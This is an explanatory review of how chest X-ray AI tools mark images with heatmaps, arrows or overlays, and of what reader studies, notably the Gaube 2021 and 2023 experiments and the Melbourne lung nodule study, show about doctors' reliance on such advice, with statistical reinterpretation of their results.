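# Heatmaps and other explanations of AI advice in chest X-ray reader studies

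## How chest X-ray AI shows its reasons and how reader studies test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for chest X-rays analyse an image and give a suggestion about disease. Many also mark the image, most often with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which regions most influenced the tool's output. Developers offer the mark as an explanation of the suggestion. Researchers test its effect on doctors in reader studies, in which doctors interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions and the researchers score their answers against a reference diagnosis.

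Suppose a doctor sees an X-ray with a line of text suggesting pneumonia and an orange patch over the lower part of one lung. If the suggestion is wrong, a patch in an odd place might help the doctor notice. But the patch might also make every suggestion more persuasive, whether right or wrong. Experiments disagree about what happens when the advice is wrong.

### The image, its readers and the AI's output

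Chest X-rays make up about a quarter of all diagnostic imaging in Western countries, according to Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*. They are hard to read because different diseases can look similar and because the image flattens the chest into two dimensions, so ribs, heart, vessels and lung overlap and can hide a small abnormality.

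Radiologists are the experts at reading chest X-rays, but internists, emergency doctors and general practitioners read them too, without a radiologist's training. In many places, no radiologist is available. Chamveha and colleagues count 1,277 radiologists in Thailand for tens of millions of chest X-rays a year. Non-experts have more to gain from good advice but less knowledge to help them catch bad advice, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

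The simplest output is a label, such as "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung). The software computes a score that rises with the evidence for a finding, and shows the label once the score passes a threshold. A mark on the image adds the finding's location. Inspectra CXR, the Thai product that Chamveha and colleagues developed, gives a score and a heatmap for each condition. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Diagnosis* that regulators put software for naming a disease and software for locating it in different categories, and that a model can do well at one task and badly at the other.

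Wrong advice is fairly common, even outside the laboratory. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives. These were research models, and the training hospital's reference labels contained errors, so a commercial tool may well do better.

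### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common methods for making heatmaps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for ordinary photographs. They designed it for convolutional neural networks, which run many small filters over an image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. One of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns an X-ray 320 pixels wide into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. The network then condenses these maps into one score per disease.

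Grad-CAM works backwards from one of the scores, such as the one for pneumonia. For every cell of every feature map, it computes the gradient of that score, which is how much the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each map to get the map's weight, which is positive if the pattern counts towards pneumonia and negative if it counts against. It then multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell. Finally, it sets negative totals to zero, to show only evidence for the disease, and enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray, smoothing between cells.

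Suppose a toy network has two feature maps of four cells each. Map A responds to hazy texture, and the gradient of the pneumonia score is 2 in each of its cells. Map B responds to sharp rib edges, and the gradient is −1 in each of its cells. The weights are therefore 2 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (haze) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Map B (rib edges) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
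| 2 × A − 1 × B | −2 | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| Heatmap, negatives set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

On the screen, the bottom right quarter is bright and the top right has a faint tint. The heatmap can't show detail finer than a cell, which in the 10-by-10 case covers 32 by 32 pixels. The patch's soft outline comes from smoothing and does not trace the disease.

In the toy example, the four totals add up to 4 before the negatives are removed. Some networks, including the widely used DenseNet-121, average each feature map and add up the averages with fixed weights. In these networks, the sum of the totals equals the pneumonia score, apart from a constant. Chapagai and colleagues therefore describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarizes. The heatmap adds only the location of that evidence, so it can't serve as a second opinion on the diagnosis.

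### Boxes, words and examples

A mark on the screen can also come from a detector, a network that has learned to output the coordinates of a box. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that puts boxes round anatomical structures on chest X-rays. Such a box is a separate prediction, which can be right or wrong whether or not the label is correct. The shape of a mark doesn't show how it was made, because software can also turn a heatmap into a box. Selvaraju and colleagues did so by discarding everything below 15% of the peak value and drawing a rectangle round the largest region left.

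In some reader studies, the researchers write the advice and draw the box themselves to imitate what an AI tool might produce. This lets them control which advice is wrong and where the box falls, but it also means the box doesn't explain any actual AI computation.

All these marks are local explanations, because each concerns one prediction for one image. A local explanation can also be a sentence, or a similar image with a known diagnosis. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general, for instance that it compares each image with typical examples of each disease. Some methods can provide both kinds of explanation. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) give the example of SHAP in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists. SHAP assigns each feature of the input a share of one prediction, and adding up these shares over many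 patients shows what the model generally relies on. Durak and colleagues also warn that when a language model writes out reasons for its diagnosis, the text may be a plausible account made up afterwards.

### Faithful, plausible, clinically correct

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, plausible if it matches what the reader expects, and clinically correct if what it marks or states is true of the patient. People often treat these three properties as the same, which causes much of the confusion about heatmaps.

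Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, use a thought experiment to distinguish a heatmap's faithfulness from its plausibility. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture in a training set is marked R, for the patient's right side, and every X-ray without a fracture is marked L. A network could learn to classify these images by the letter alone. A heatmap highlighting the letter would then be faithful, though a radiologist would find it absurd. One that highlighted bones at random would look sensible and sometimes land on the fracture, but it would be unfaithful.

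Real networks do take such shortcuts. In one image, Wienholt and colleagues' network wrongly reported a pneumothorax, and all four heatmap methods they compared highlighted a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition, not a sign of it. A doctor who saw the highlighted tube would have had good reason to reject the finding. Advocates hope heatmaps will help doctors in this way. It was possible here because the heatmap accurately showed what the network relied on, and a doctor could see that this was a poor reason for the finding.

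An explanation can also be plausible but clinically wrong. A blood vessel running straight towards the viewer can look like a small nodule, and a heatmap patch over it may convince a hurried reader that it is one.

Each quality needs its own test. To test faithfulness, researchers can scramble the network's learned weights and check whether the heatmap changes, as it should. Durak and colleagues describe an influential experiment in which several methods still produced similar heatmaps after scrambling, but the Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues did change. To test plausibility, researchers ask radiologists for ratings. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, two radiologists scored heatmaps from 1 to 5. To test whether the marked location is clinically correct, researchers compare it with radiologists' outlines.

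### How well heatmaps locate disease

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested how accurately eight heatmap methods located abnormalities on chest X-rays and how robust the methods were. Later work builds on the benchmark that Saporta, Gui and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), which was published in a journal in October 2022. They ran seven methods on X-rays from Stanford with ten kinds of finding, from an enlarged heart to pacemakers and other devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same findings so that the heatmaps could be compared with radiologists.

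The comparison measured overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area shared by the mark and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover. Hit rate is more lenient and measures how often the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the outline. Grad-CAM did best overall of the seven methods but did worse than the radiologists. Its average overlap was 26.6% worse than theirs in the preprint and 24% worse in the journal version, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Its hit rate was 29.4% worse in the preprint. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred several times in one image. For devices, the network's labels scored 0.969, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, but the hottest point lay on the device only 36% of the time.

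Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the network or the heatmap method was to blame. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a radiologist asked to mark an enlarged heart outlines the whole heart, whereas a network may need only its edges. A heatmap that accurately shows what the network used would then score poorly against the radiologist's outline.

Later work on the same Stanford images has not closed the gap. Wienholt and colleagues built a network that divides the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each separately and averages the scores, so the map shows each square's exact contribution. The network did better than Grad-CAM but still far worse than radiologists. Gosai and colleagues told general-purpose models which disease was present and asked them to choose the grid square where it was most prominent.

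| Study | What produced the location | Hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues | Grad-CAM (result from the 2022 benchmark) | 59.9% | 80.1% |
| Gosai and colleagues | GPT-5, then newly released | 49.7% | 80.1% |
| Wienholt and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 37.6% | 81.4% |
| Wienholt and colleagues | Network that judges squares separately | 48.5% | 81.4% |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 57.5% | 88.8% |
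| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 38.1% | 88.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies used different networks and somewhat different selections of findings. The 2022 benchmark also counted only images in which the network had detected the disease, which inflates the heatmap's score. The figures can be even lower on images from outside Stanford. On the Hanoi images, the convolutional network's hit rate was 32.7%.

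Chamveha and colleagues (2026) report that their own product's heatmaps located 77.9% of lesions, with about 0.6 false locations per image. They used a network designed to produce sharper maps, and X-rays from their own country. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), however, experts graded 116 heatmaps and found 54.3% acceptable, while 26.7% missed the disease, mostly because the hot spot sat on pacemaker leads or other hardware.

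None of this shows whether heatmaps can distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, which is what a doctor needs to know. Chapagai and colleagues came closest to testing this, though their study involved no doctors. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, as opposed to the neck, arms or margins, and checked whether correct findings had more concentrated maps. When one correct and one wrong finding were picked at random, the correct one had the higher value 48% of the time for the convolutional network at its home hospital and 52% for the transformer, about the same as chance. The figure rose to 62% for the convolutional network in Hanoi, but the network's own confidence was a better guide there, at about 69%. Their explanation is that a confident false alarm rests on something in the image that resembles disease, which usually lies in the chest too.

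Their measure is crude because it counts a patch on the wrong lung as being on the chest, even though a radiologist would see the mistake at once. Still, the result suggests that obviously misplaced patches are too rare to rely on. For the convolutional network, fewer than 3% of flagged findings had a map less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be.

### What a reader study can show

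Learning how doctors interpret the highlighted patch requires testing doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early test on untrained people, who could pick the stronger of two networks from a sharper variant of the team's heatmaps, even when both networks gave the same answers. But judging a network over several images is a different task from catching one bad suggestion.

The most important design choice in a reader study is the comparison group. If doctors with advice and a heatmap do better than doctors working alone, the advice may explain the whole difference. To measure what the heatmap adds, a study needs a group that gets the same advice without it. Comparing a heatmap with another explanation shows which works better, but not whether either is better than no explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026)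 reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Some of these studies made no comparison and only collected ratings.

Researchers must also decide whether every doctor works under every condition or under only one. A within-reader design compares each doctor with themselves across conditions, so differences in skill between doctors don't distort the result. However, doctors may remember an image or carry suspicions from one condition into the next. A between-reader design, in which each doctor works under only one condition, avoids this carry-over but needs many more doctors. Small numbers of readers are a weakness of the field, and Ud Din and colleagues rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

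Studies that use a real AI show doctors the kinds of errors and heatmaps they would see in practice, but there may be too few serious errors to analyse. With simulated advice, researchers can include enough of these errors. However, a box that a researcher has drawn neatly round a nodule marks it much better than the average Grad-CAM patch, so a benefit from such boxes may not carry over to real heatmaps.

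The share of wrong advice can reverse a study's headline. Imagine a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a heatmap that makes doctors more compliant: they follow correct advice 90% of the time instead of 80%, and wrong advice 50% of the time instead of 30%. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, the heatmap raises the number of correct diagnoses from 79 to 86. If the AI is right in only 50, the same heatmap lowers it from 75 to 70. The doctors behave identically in both studies. For this reason a single accuracy figure is of little use, and a study has to report results separately for right and wrong advice:

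| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Even these counts need a baseline, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. If 20% of doctors miss a nodule unaided and 30% miss it when the AI reports no abnormality, the advice accounts for only the extra ten percentage points. Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing against a group without AI, or by recording each doctor's diagnosis before the advice appears and counting who switches.

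Besides accuracy, reader studies can measure reading time and trust. A heatmap adds something to inspect, but it may also shorten the search. Trust is harder to measure because what doctors report in questionnaires can differ from what they do. Their behavior can be measured by how often they agree with the AI, how often they change their answers after seeing its advice, and how quickly they work. In the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, heatmaps and similar explanations more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

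## Marked X-rays with correct advice: the 2021 and 2023 experiments by Gaube and colleagues

Research on marked X-rays owes a good deal to *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which used unmarked images. The researchers gave doctors written diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and told them it came from either an AI or a radiologist. Two years later, the team added arrows to the same images and gave only correct advice.

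### The 2021 experiment

The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 non-experts (80 internists and 47 emergency doctors) from hospitals in the United States and Canada. They had practiced for about six years on average. Every doctor read the same eight cases online. Each case included a short patient history, a chest X-ray in a viewer with zoom and contrast controls, and advice that listed findings and gave a primary diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, which were chosen at random.

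Human experts wrote all the advice. Some doctors read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both advisers were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field", so any difference in the doctors' behaviour should come from the label.

The X-rays are from MIMIC, a public American database. The right diagnoses are pneumonia, fluid in the lungs, a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), a dislocated collarbone, a broken rib, two pneumothoraces and a normal chest. The hernia and one pneumothorax are known to be easy to miss because they lie where readers often fail to look, behind the heart and at the very top of the lung. The wrong advice was plausible. For the broken rib, for example, it was a lung nodule, which overlapping ribs can look like. A team from Johns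 Hopkins and Maryland later reused the eight cases with wrong advice and two kinds of explanation.

The doctors could agree with the suggested diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and name another. Both kinds of agreement counted as accurate when the advice was right, and any disagreement counted as accurate when it was wrong, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. "Accuracy" with wrong advice therefore measures how often doctors rejected the advice, not how often they reached the correct diagnosis.

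Radiologists scored 40.10 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and non-experts scored 37.53 points higher. Gaube and colleagues give only these differences in the text, but one can work out the actual scores from their counts of individual doctors. Each doctor had two wrong suggestions to catch. Among radiologists, 28.26% caught both and 27.54% caught neither, so the other 44.20% caught one. On average, radiologists therefore caught about 50% of the wrong suggestions.

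| | Radiologists | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Went wrong both times with wrong advice | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Rejected wrong advice once | 44.20% | 40.95% |
| Rejected wrong advice both times | 28.26% | 17.32% |
| Average accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Average accuracy with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |

Radiologists were much better than non-experts at telling good advice from bad, even though the differences of 40 and 38 points are similar. Radiologists accepted about 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Non-experts accepted about 75% of the right advice and 62% of the wrong advice, so whether the advice was right made little difference to whether they accepted it.

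Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, and non-experts rated it 0.4 points lower, but many doctors still accepted it. Both groups were also less confident when their diagnoses were wrong.

Nobody read an X-ray without advice, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes the advice caused. Gaube and colleagues defend this design by arguing that checking a suggestion is a different task from reading an image without one, and that doctors in practice often have a colleague's opinion available. Those are fair reasons for comparing advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a human, but the design does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. Participants may also have been quicker to agree with the advice because the whole study took 10 to 15 minutes and no patient depended on their answers.

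### Are some doctors more susceptible than others?

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who went wrong both times "susceptible". The word suggests a stable trait, but two cases are too few to show one. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting any wrong suggestion, 25% would accept both wrong suggestions and 25% would reject both by luck alone. The observed figures are 28% and 28%. For non-experts with a uniform 38% chance, luck would lead 39% to accept both and 14% to reject both, compared with 42% and 17% observed. Both groups have slightly more doctors at the extremes than luck predicts, so doctors may differ somewhat in susceptibility, but luck could explain most of the spread. None of the characteristics the team measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

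*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on individual differences. In the study, 140 radiologists gave probabilities for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, with and without predictions from a real AI. The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain.

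Yu and colleagues also show how easily chance can make weak readers appear to benefit most from AI. A radiologist who does unusually badly on a case without AI will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without it. This creates a false pattern if researchers use the same cases to measure both unaided skill and the gain from AI. When the team used the same cases for both, they found a highly statistically significant link between weaker skill and larger gains. When they measured skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, the link was no longer significant.

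Experience seems to matter when the advice is wrong, at least in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, who measured the net effect of all the AI's predictions, good and bad.

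Doctors also differ outside experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. It found that after five years of use, radiologists still varied widely in how readily they accepted the AI's findings.

### The 2023 experiment: arrows on the image

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 non-experts on the same eight cases. This time all the advice was correct. In four cases, chosen at random for each doctor, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The other four had only the written advice. As before, each doctor saw only one source label, CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson.

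This design isolates the effect of the mark, but a senior radiologist placed the arrows and six others checked the material beforehand, so the marks were more accurate than most real heatmaps. The team says it chose arrows because existing AI products typically use them.

The analysis covers only six of the eight cases. The team had little choice but to drop the normal chest X-ray, which had no abnormality to mark, and another case that lost its arrows to a technical fault. That left each doctor with about three marked and three unmarked images. It also removed the only healthy patient, so the experiment can't measure false alarms.

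With arrows, non-experts were 5.66 percentage points more accurate (p = .042, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if arrows had no effect). Radiologists were 3.41 points more accurate (p = .120), which is consistent with chance. The paper's title relies on this contrast, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. The regression didn't test for such a difference. The gains differ by 2.25 points, and the two p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for that difference, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that arrows help non-experts more.

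Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have had little room to improve because they already did very well. This fits the results on one hard case, where accuracy was much lower than on the others, as in 2021, and the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too. Alternatively, radiologists may not need arrows because a written finding already tells them where to look. One case is not enough to decide between these explanations, and the study had fewer than the planned 128 doctors per group, which made small effects harder to detect.

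The marks changed the doctors' opinions less than their diagnoses. Non-experts rated marked advice 0.24 points higher on the seven-point scale (p = .011), and radiologists rated it 0.11 points higher (p = .195). Neither group became noticeably more confident in its own diagnoses. The team had expected doctors to be surer about accepting or rejecting the advice when they could see the relevant area. They found the lack of a noticeable increase especially odd in non-experts, whose confidence was not high to begin with. They did not record reading time, though they suspected that arrows would shorten it.

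### Do the arrows help when the advice comes from an AI?

The paper's main statistical result is an odds ratio of 2.30 for arrows (p = .002). Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.30 gives 9.2 to 1, or about 90% accuracy.

Besides the odds ratio of 2.30 for arrows, the regression has an odds ratio of 2.10 for the AI label and an interaction of 0.57, the factor by which the effect of arrows changes when the label is AI instead of human. The paper's description implies that the absence of arrows, the human label and being a non-expert are all coded as 0, and their opposites as 1. With that coding, 2.30 is the effect of arrows on human-labelled advice only, not their overall effect. For AI-labelled advice, the effect is 2.30 × 0.57, or about 1.31.

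| | Odds without arrows | Odds with arrows | Odds ratio for arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 5.9 to 1 (85%) | 13.5 to 1 (93%) | 2.30 |
| AI label | 12.3 to 1 (92%) | 16.1 to 1 (94%) | 1.31 |

These figures are the regression's predictions for a non-expert just starting practice, with average attitudes, reading a case of average difficulty. They are higher than the raw averages, which include harder cases and weaker readers.

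The observed results support this reading of the coding. Allowing for variation among doctors and cases, it predicts that radiologists will be right about 88% of the time with human-labelled advice and no arrows, and about 94% of the time with AI-labelled advice and arrows. The observed figures were 88.00% and 94.61%. If the team had instead coded the conditions as −½ and +½, 2.30 would be an average over both labels, and the first prediction would be only about 78%.

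The evidence that arrows helped is therefore clearest for advice that doctors believed came from a human colleague. For advice labelled as coming from AI, the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.8 to 2.2 around the odds ratio of 1.31, so the arrows may have helped a good deal or not at all. The interaction between arrows and label isn't significant (p = .139), so the data are also compatible with arrows working equally well under both labels.

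Accuracy was highest with marked AI advice, at 86.84% for non-experts and 94.61% for radiologists, as Gaube and colleagues emphasize, but the AI label accounts for part of this result. They also point out that non-experts in this condition came close to the 88.00% that radiologists reached with unmarked human advice. However, the radiologists in that comparison had neither arrows nor the AI label. When both groups had marked AI advice, radiologists' accuracy was nearly eight points higher.

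### Does it matter whether the label says AI or human?

In the 2021 experiment, radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI (p = .001), but they followed it just as readily. Non-experts showed no clear preference in their ratings, and the label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group.

The 2023 results differ. The AI label raised accuracy in the combined regression, but in separate analyses the gains of 4.22 points for non-experts and 3.15 for radiologists were not significant. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident with AI-labelled advice, while non-experts' confidence barely changed. According to the abstract, doctors rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the paper's regression doesn't support this (estimated difference 0.03 points, p = .771).

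The radiologists' dislike of AI advice in the 2021 experiment had disappeared by 2023. To find out why, Gaube and colleagues compared how doctors in the two experiments rated correct advice on unmarked X-rays. Human-labelled advice scored 5.28 in 2021 and 5.26 in 2023, but AI-labelled advice rose from 4.96 to 5.28. In 2021 the doctors had also seen the adviser make mistakes, and earlier research suggests that people forgive a machine's errors less easily than a person's. This is a plausible explanation for the change, though the two experiments used different doctors and were two years apart.

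Two studies of other tasks also found that labelling advice as AI or human has little effect on decisions. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) found that lay people deciding whether to agree with advice on whether a limb X-ray showed a fracture took about 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, but agreed with it about as often as with advice labelled human. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested students and personnel staff who screened job applicants' CVs. Students did slightly better with human-labelled advice, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for attitudes and experience. Personnel staff showed no effect.

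### Better judgement or readier agreement?

All the advice in the 2023 experiment was correct, so answering accurately meant agreeing with it. A doctor who clicked "agree" eight times without opening an image would have scored 100%. The 5.66-point gain therefore means that the arrows led non-experts to agree more often, which they might have done for two very different reasons.

The arrows may have improved the doctors' judgement by pointing to signs that are easy to overlook, such as the thin line of a pneumothorax at the top of the lung. If so, a doctor given wrong advice would have followed the arrow, found nothing, and rejected the diagnosis. Or the arrows may have made the advice more convincing whether or not the image supported it. In that case, a doctor who saw an arrow pointing at overlapping ribs would have been more likely to accept a nodule that wasn't there.

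Both accounts predict more agreement with correct advice. They differ only in what they predict for incorrect advice, so an experiment without incorrect advice can't distinguish between them, however many doctors take part. The 2021 experiment included both kinds of advice, so it could measure how well doctors told them apart.

Other research has found that one of these abilities can improve while the other worsens. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's right answer 34% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77% of the time when it had one. But physicians who had been right rejected the model's wrong answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time with one. Cited answers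 may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change. Still, a study that had scored only the model's right answers would have reported a large benefit.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of this with increasingly detailed displays of AI advice. Between the two displays it compares, people followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%), though only the first change was statistically clear. In an art task with non-experts, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that the people who did best with misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (correlation −.42). Good results with right advice are therefore a poor guide to how the same people will handle wrong advice.

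Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they feared that, with only eight cases, a couple of obvious errors would lead doctors to dismiss the adviser altogether. They did not claim that arrows protect against errors. They expected their participants to be misled by wrong advice, because these doctors had been about as accurate with correct, unmarked advice as those in 2021 (p = .09 for the difference). This inference is weak because it again uses behaviour with correct advice to predict behaviour with wrong advice. It also does not show whether arrows would have made doctors more or less likely to follow wrong advice.

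Some of the same researchers tested that question directly with CVs. Cecil and colleagues gave students 16 CVs each and simulated AI advice that was right three times in four. For some students, a heatmap coloured the words that had supposedly mattered most to the AI. In the first of two experiments with these heatmaps, students without advice judged 70.6% of the CVs correctly. Those with advice judged 78.4% correctly when it was right and 61.1% when it was wrong. The heatmaps had no significant effect, whether the advice was right or wrong. When it was wrong, students with heatmaps made slightly better decisions in the first experiment and slightly worse ones in the second, which had no time limit, but both differences were within chance. Coloured words on a CV are very different from arrows on a chest X-ray, and most of these students had little or no experience of hiring, but in this test,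 seeing what the AI had supposedly relied on did not help them notice when it was wrong.

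## Text, score or image overlay: the Melbourne lung nodule study

Gaube and colleagues tested arrows placed by a senior radiologist, accompanied by advice that was always right. In a commercial product, software places the marks and the advice can be wrong. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) tested one such product in Melbourne in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass*. Radiologists detected nodules better when the AI gave its result as text, but showed no significant improvement when it added a confidence score, or a score and an image overlay. The overlay finding is much less certain than this summary suggests.

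### Ten radiologists, 140 X-rays, four conditions

Eight qualified radiologists and two trainees looked for nodules and masses, rounded spots in the lung that may be cancer. They read X-rays without AI, with text stating the AI's result, with that text and a confidence score, and with both plus an overlay marking the location on the image. They had 25 seconds per case. A four-week gap between readings made them less likely to remember an image.

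Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, including this one. They report that each Melbourne reader saw 70 to 140 of the images, in randomly assigned sets, so that no reader would see the same image in two conditions. This is a sensible precaution against memory effects, but it means a reader may have had easier images with one display than with another, which adds noise to the comparison.

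Accounts of the study differ on how many X-rays contained a nodule. Tang and colleagues report 81 X-rays with nodules, confirmed by tissue samples, and 59 that CT scans had shown to be normal. Zhao and colleagues give the same numbers. The manufacturer's summary of Tang's 2023 conference poster reverses them, with 81 negative and 59 positive. This is evidently an error, because the manufacturer's website also carries Tang and colleagues' abstract with the original figures.

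With the correct split, 58% of the X-rays showed a nodule, far more than in routine practice. Zhao and colleagues warn that readers who know a set is rich in cancers may decide differently. Requiring a tissue sample also favours nodules that a doctor had already found suspicious enough to sample. Tang and colleagues list possible selection bias among the study's limitations.

The software was Annalise Enterprise CXR, made by Annalise.ai, whose radiology products are now branded Harrison.ai. It reports 124 kinds of finding and has regulatory clearance in Australia and Europe. The study used a customised version of the company's demonstration interface. All eleven authors worked in the radiology department of the Royal Melbourne Hospital, and none listed Annalise.ai as an employer. They declared no funding.

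### What the radiologists detected

The study measured detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen X-ray with a nodule more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, with ties counting half. Unaided, the radiologists ranked about 82 of 100 such pairs correctly.

| Condition | AUC | Difference from no AI | P-value | Rough 95% interval for the difference |
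|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | | | |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 | < .001 | +0.02 to +0.08 at the widest |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 | .46 | −0.18 to +0.08 |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 | .66 | −0.11 to +0.07 |

The AUCs and P-values are the published ones. The intervals are approximations calculated from them, assuming the team used ordinary two-sided tests.

The gain from text is modest, at five more correct pairs in a hundred, but the evidence for it is good. It would remain significant after correcting for three comparisons. However, the text was the AI advice itself, not an explanation of it, so the study's one significant result shows that advice helped but does not show whether giving the reasons for it helps.

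An AUC doesn't distinguish between finding more nodules (higher sensitivity) and raising fewer false alarms (higher specificity), and the abstract doesn't report sensitivity or specificity for any display. Zhao and colleagues pooled seven chest X-ray studies of lung cancer and found that sensitivity was 55% without AI and 62% with it, while specificity barely changed, from 90% to 91%. If the Melbourne readers were typical, text mostly helped them find nodules they would have missed. But the confidence intervals in the pooled results overlap, so even the general pattern is uncertain.

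The abstract also doesn't report separately on the X-rays the AI got right and those it got wrong, so these results can't show whether any of the displays increased overreliance.

The published tests compare each display with no AI, so none of them isolates what the overlay adds. Only one pair of conditions differs in the overlay alone. Both show the text and score, and the AUC was 0.80 with the overlay and 0.77 without it. The abstract reports no test of that difference, which could easily be chance given the uncertainty in the two figures.

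The largest drop, from 0.87 to 0.77, came when the display added the score to the text. If extra information did hurt these radiologists' performance, the score is a more likely cause than the overlay. This study does not show that text beats heatmaps, because its text-only and overlay displays differed in two ways.

### Why "no significant gain" is not harm

The P-values don't support the conclusion that the two richer displays made the radiologists worse, although both had a lower AUC than no AI. If the overlay display had no effect, a difference of 0.02 or more in either direction would occur about 66% of the time. The interval in the table runs from a serious loss to a gain of 0.07, which is larger than the gain from text. The data are therefore compatible with an overlay display that harms radiologists, has no effect or helps them as much as text did.

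Text raised the AUC by 0.05 and the score display lowered it by 0.05, but oddly, the first change is highly significant while the second is far from significant. The standard error of the second change must be several times larger.

One possible reason is that radiologists responded similarly to the text but very differently to the score. As an invented example, suppose all ten readers gained close to 0.05 from text. The average is +0.05, and chance is a poor explanation for it. Now suppose that with the score, five readers gained 0.15 and the other five lost 0.25. The average is −0.05, but a standard test gives a P-value of about .47, almost the published one. Differences in the images each reader saw could also have contributed. But Yu and colleagues did find a split of this kind in their larger group of radiologists. If that happened in Melbourne, the average hides the fact that the score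 helped some readers and harmed others.

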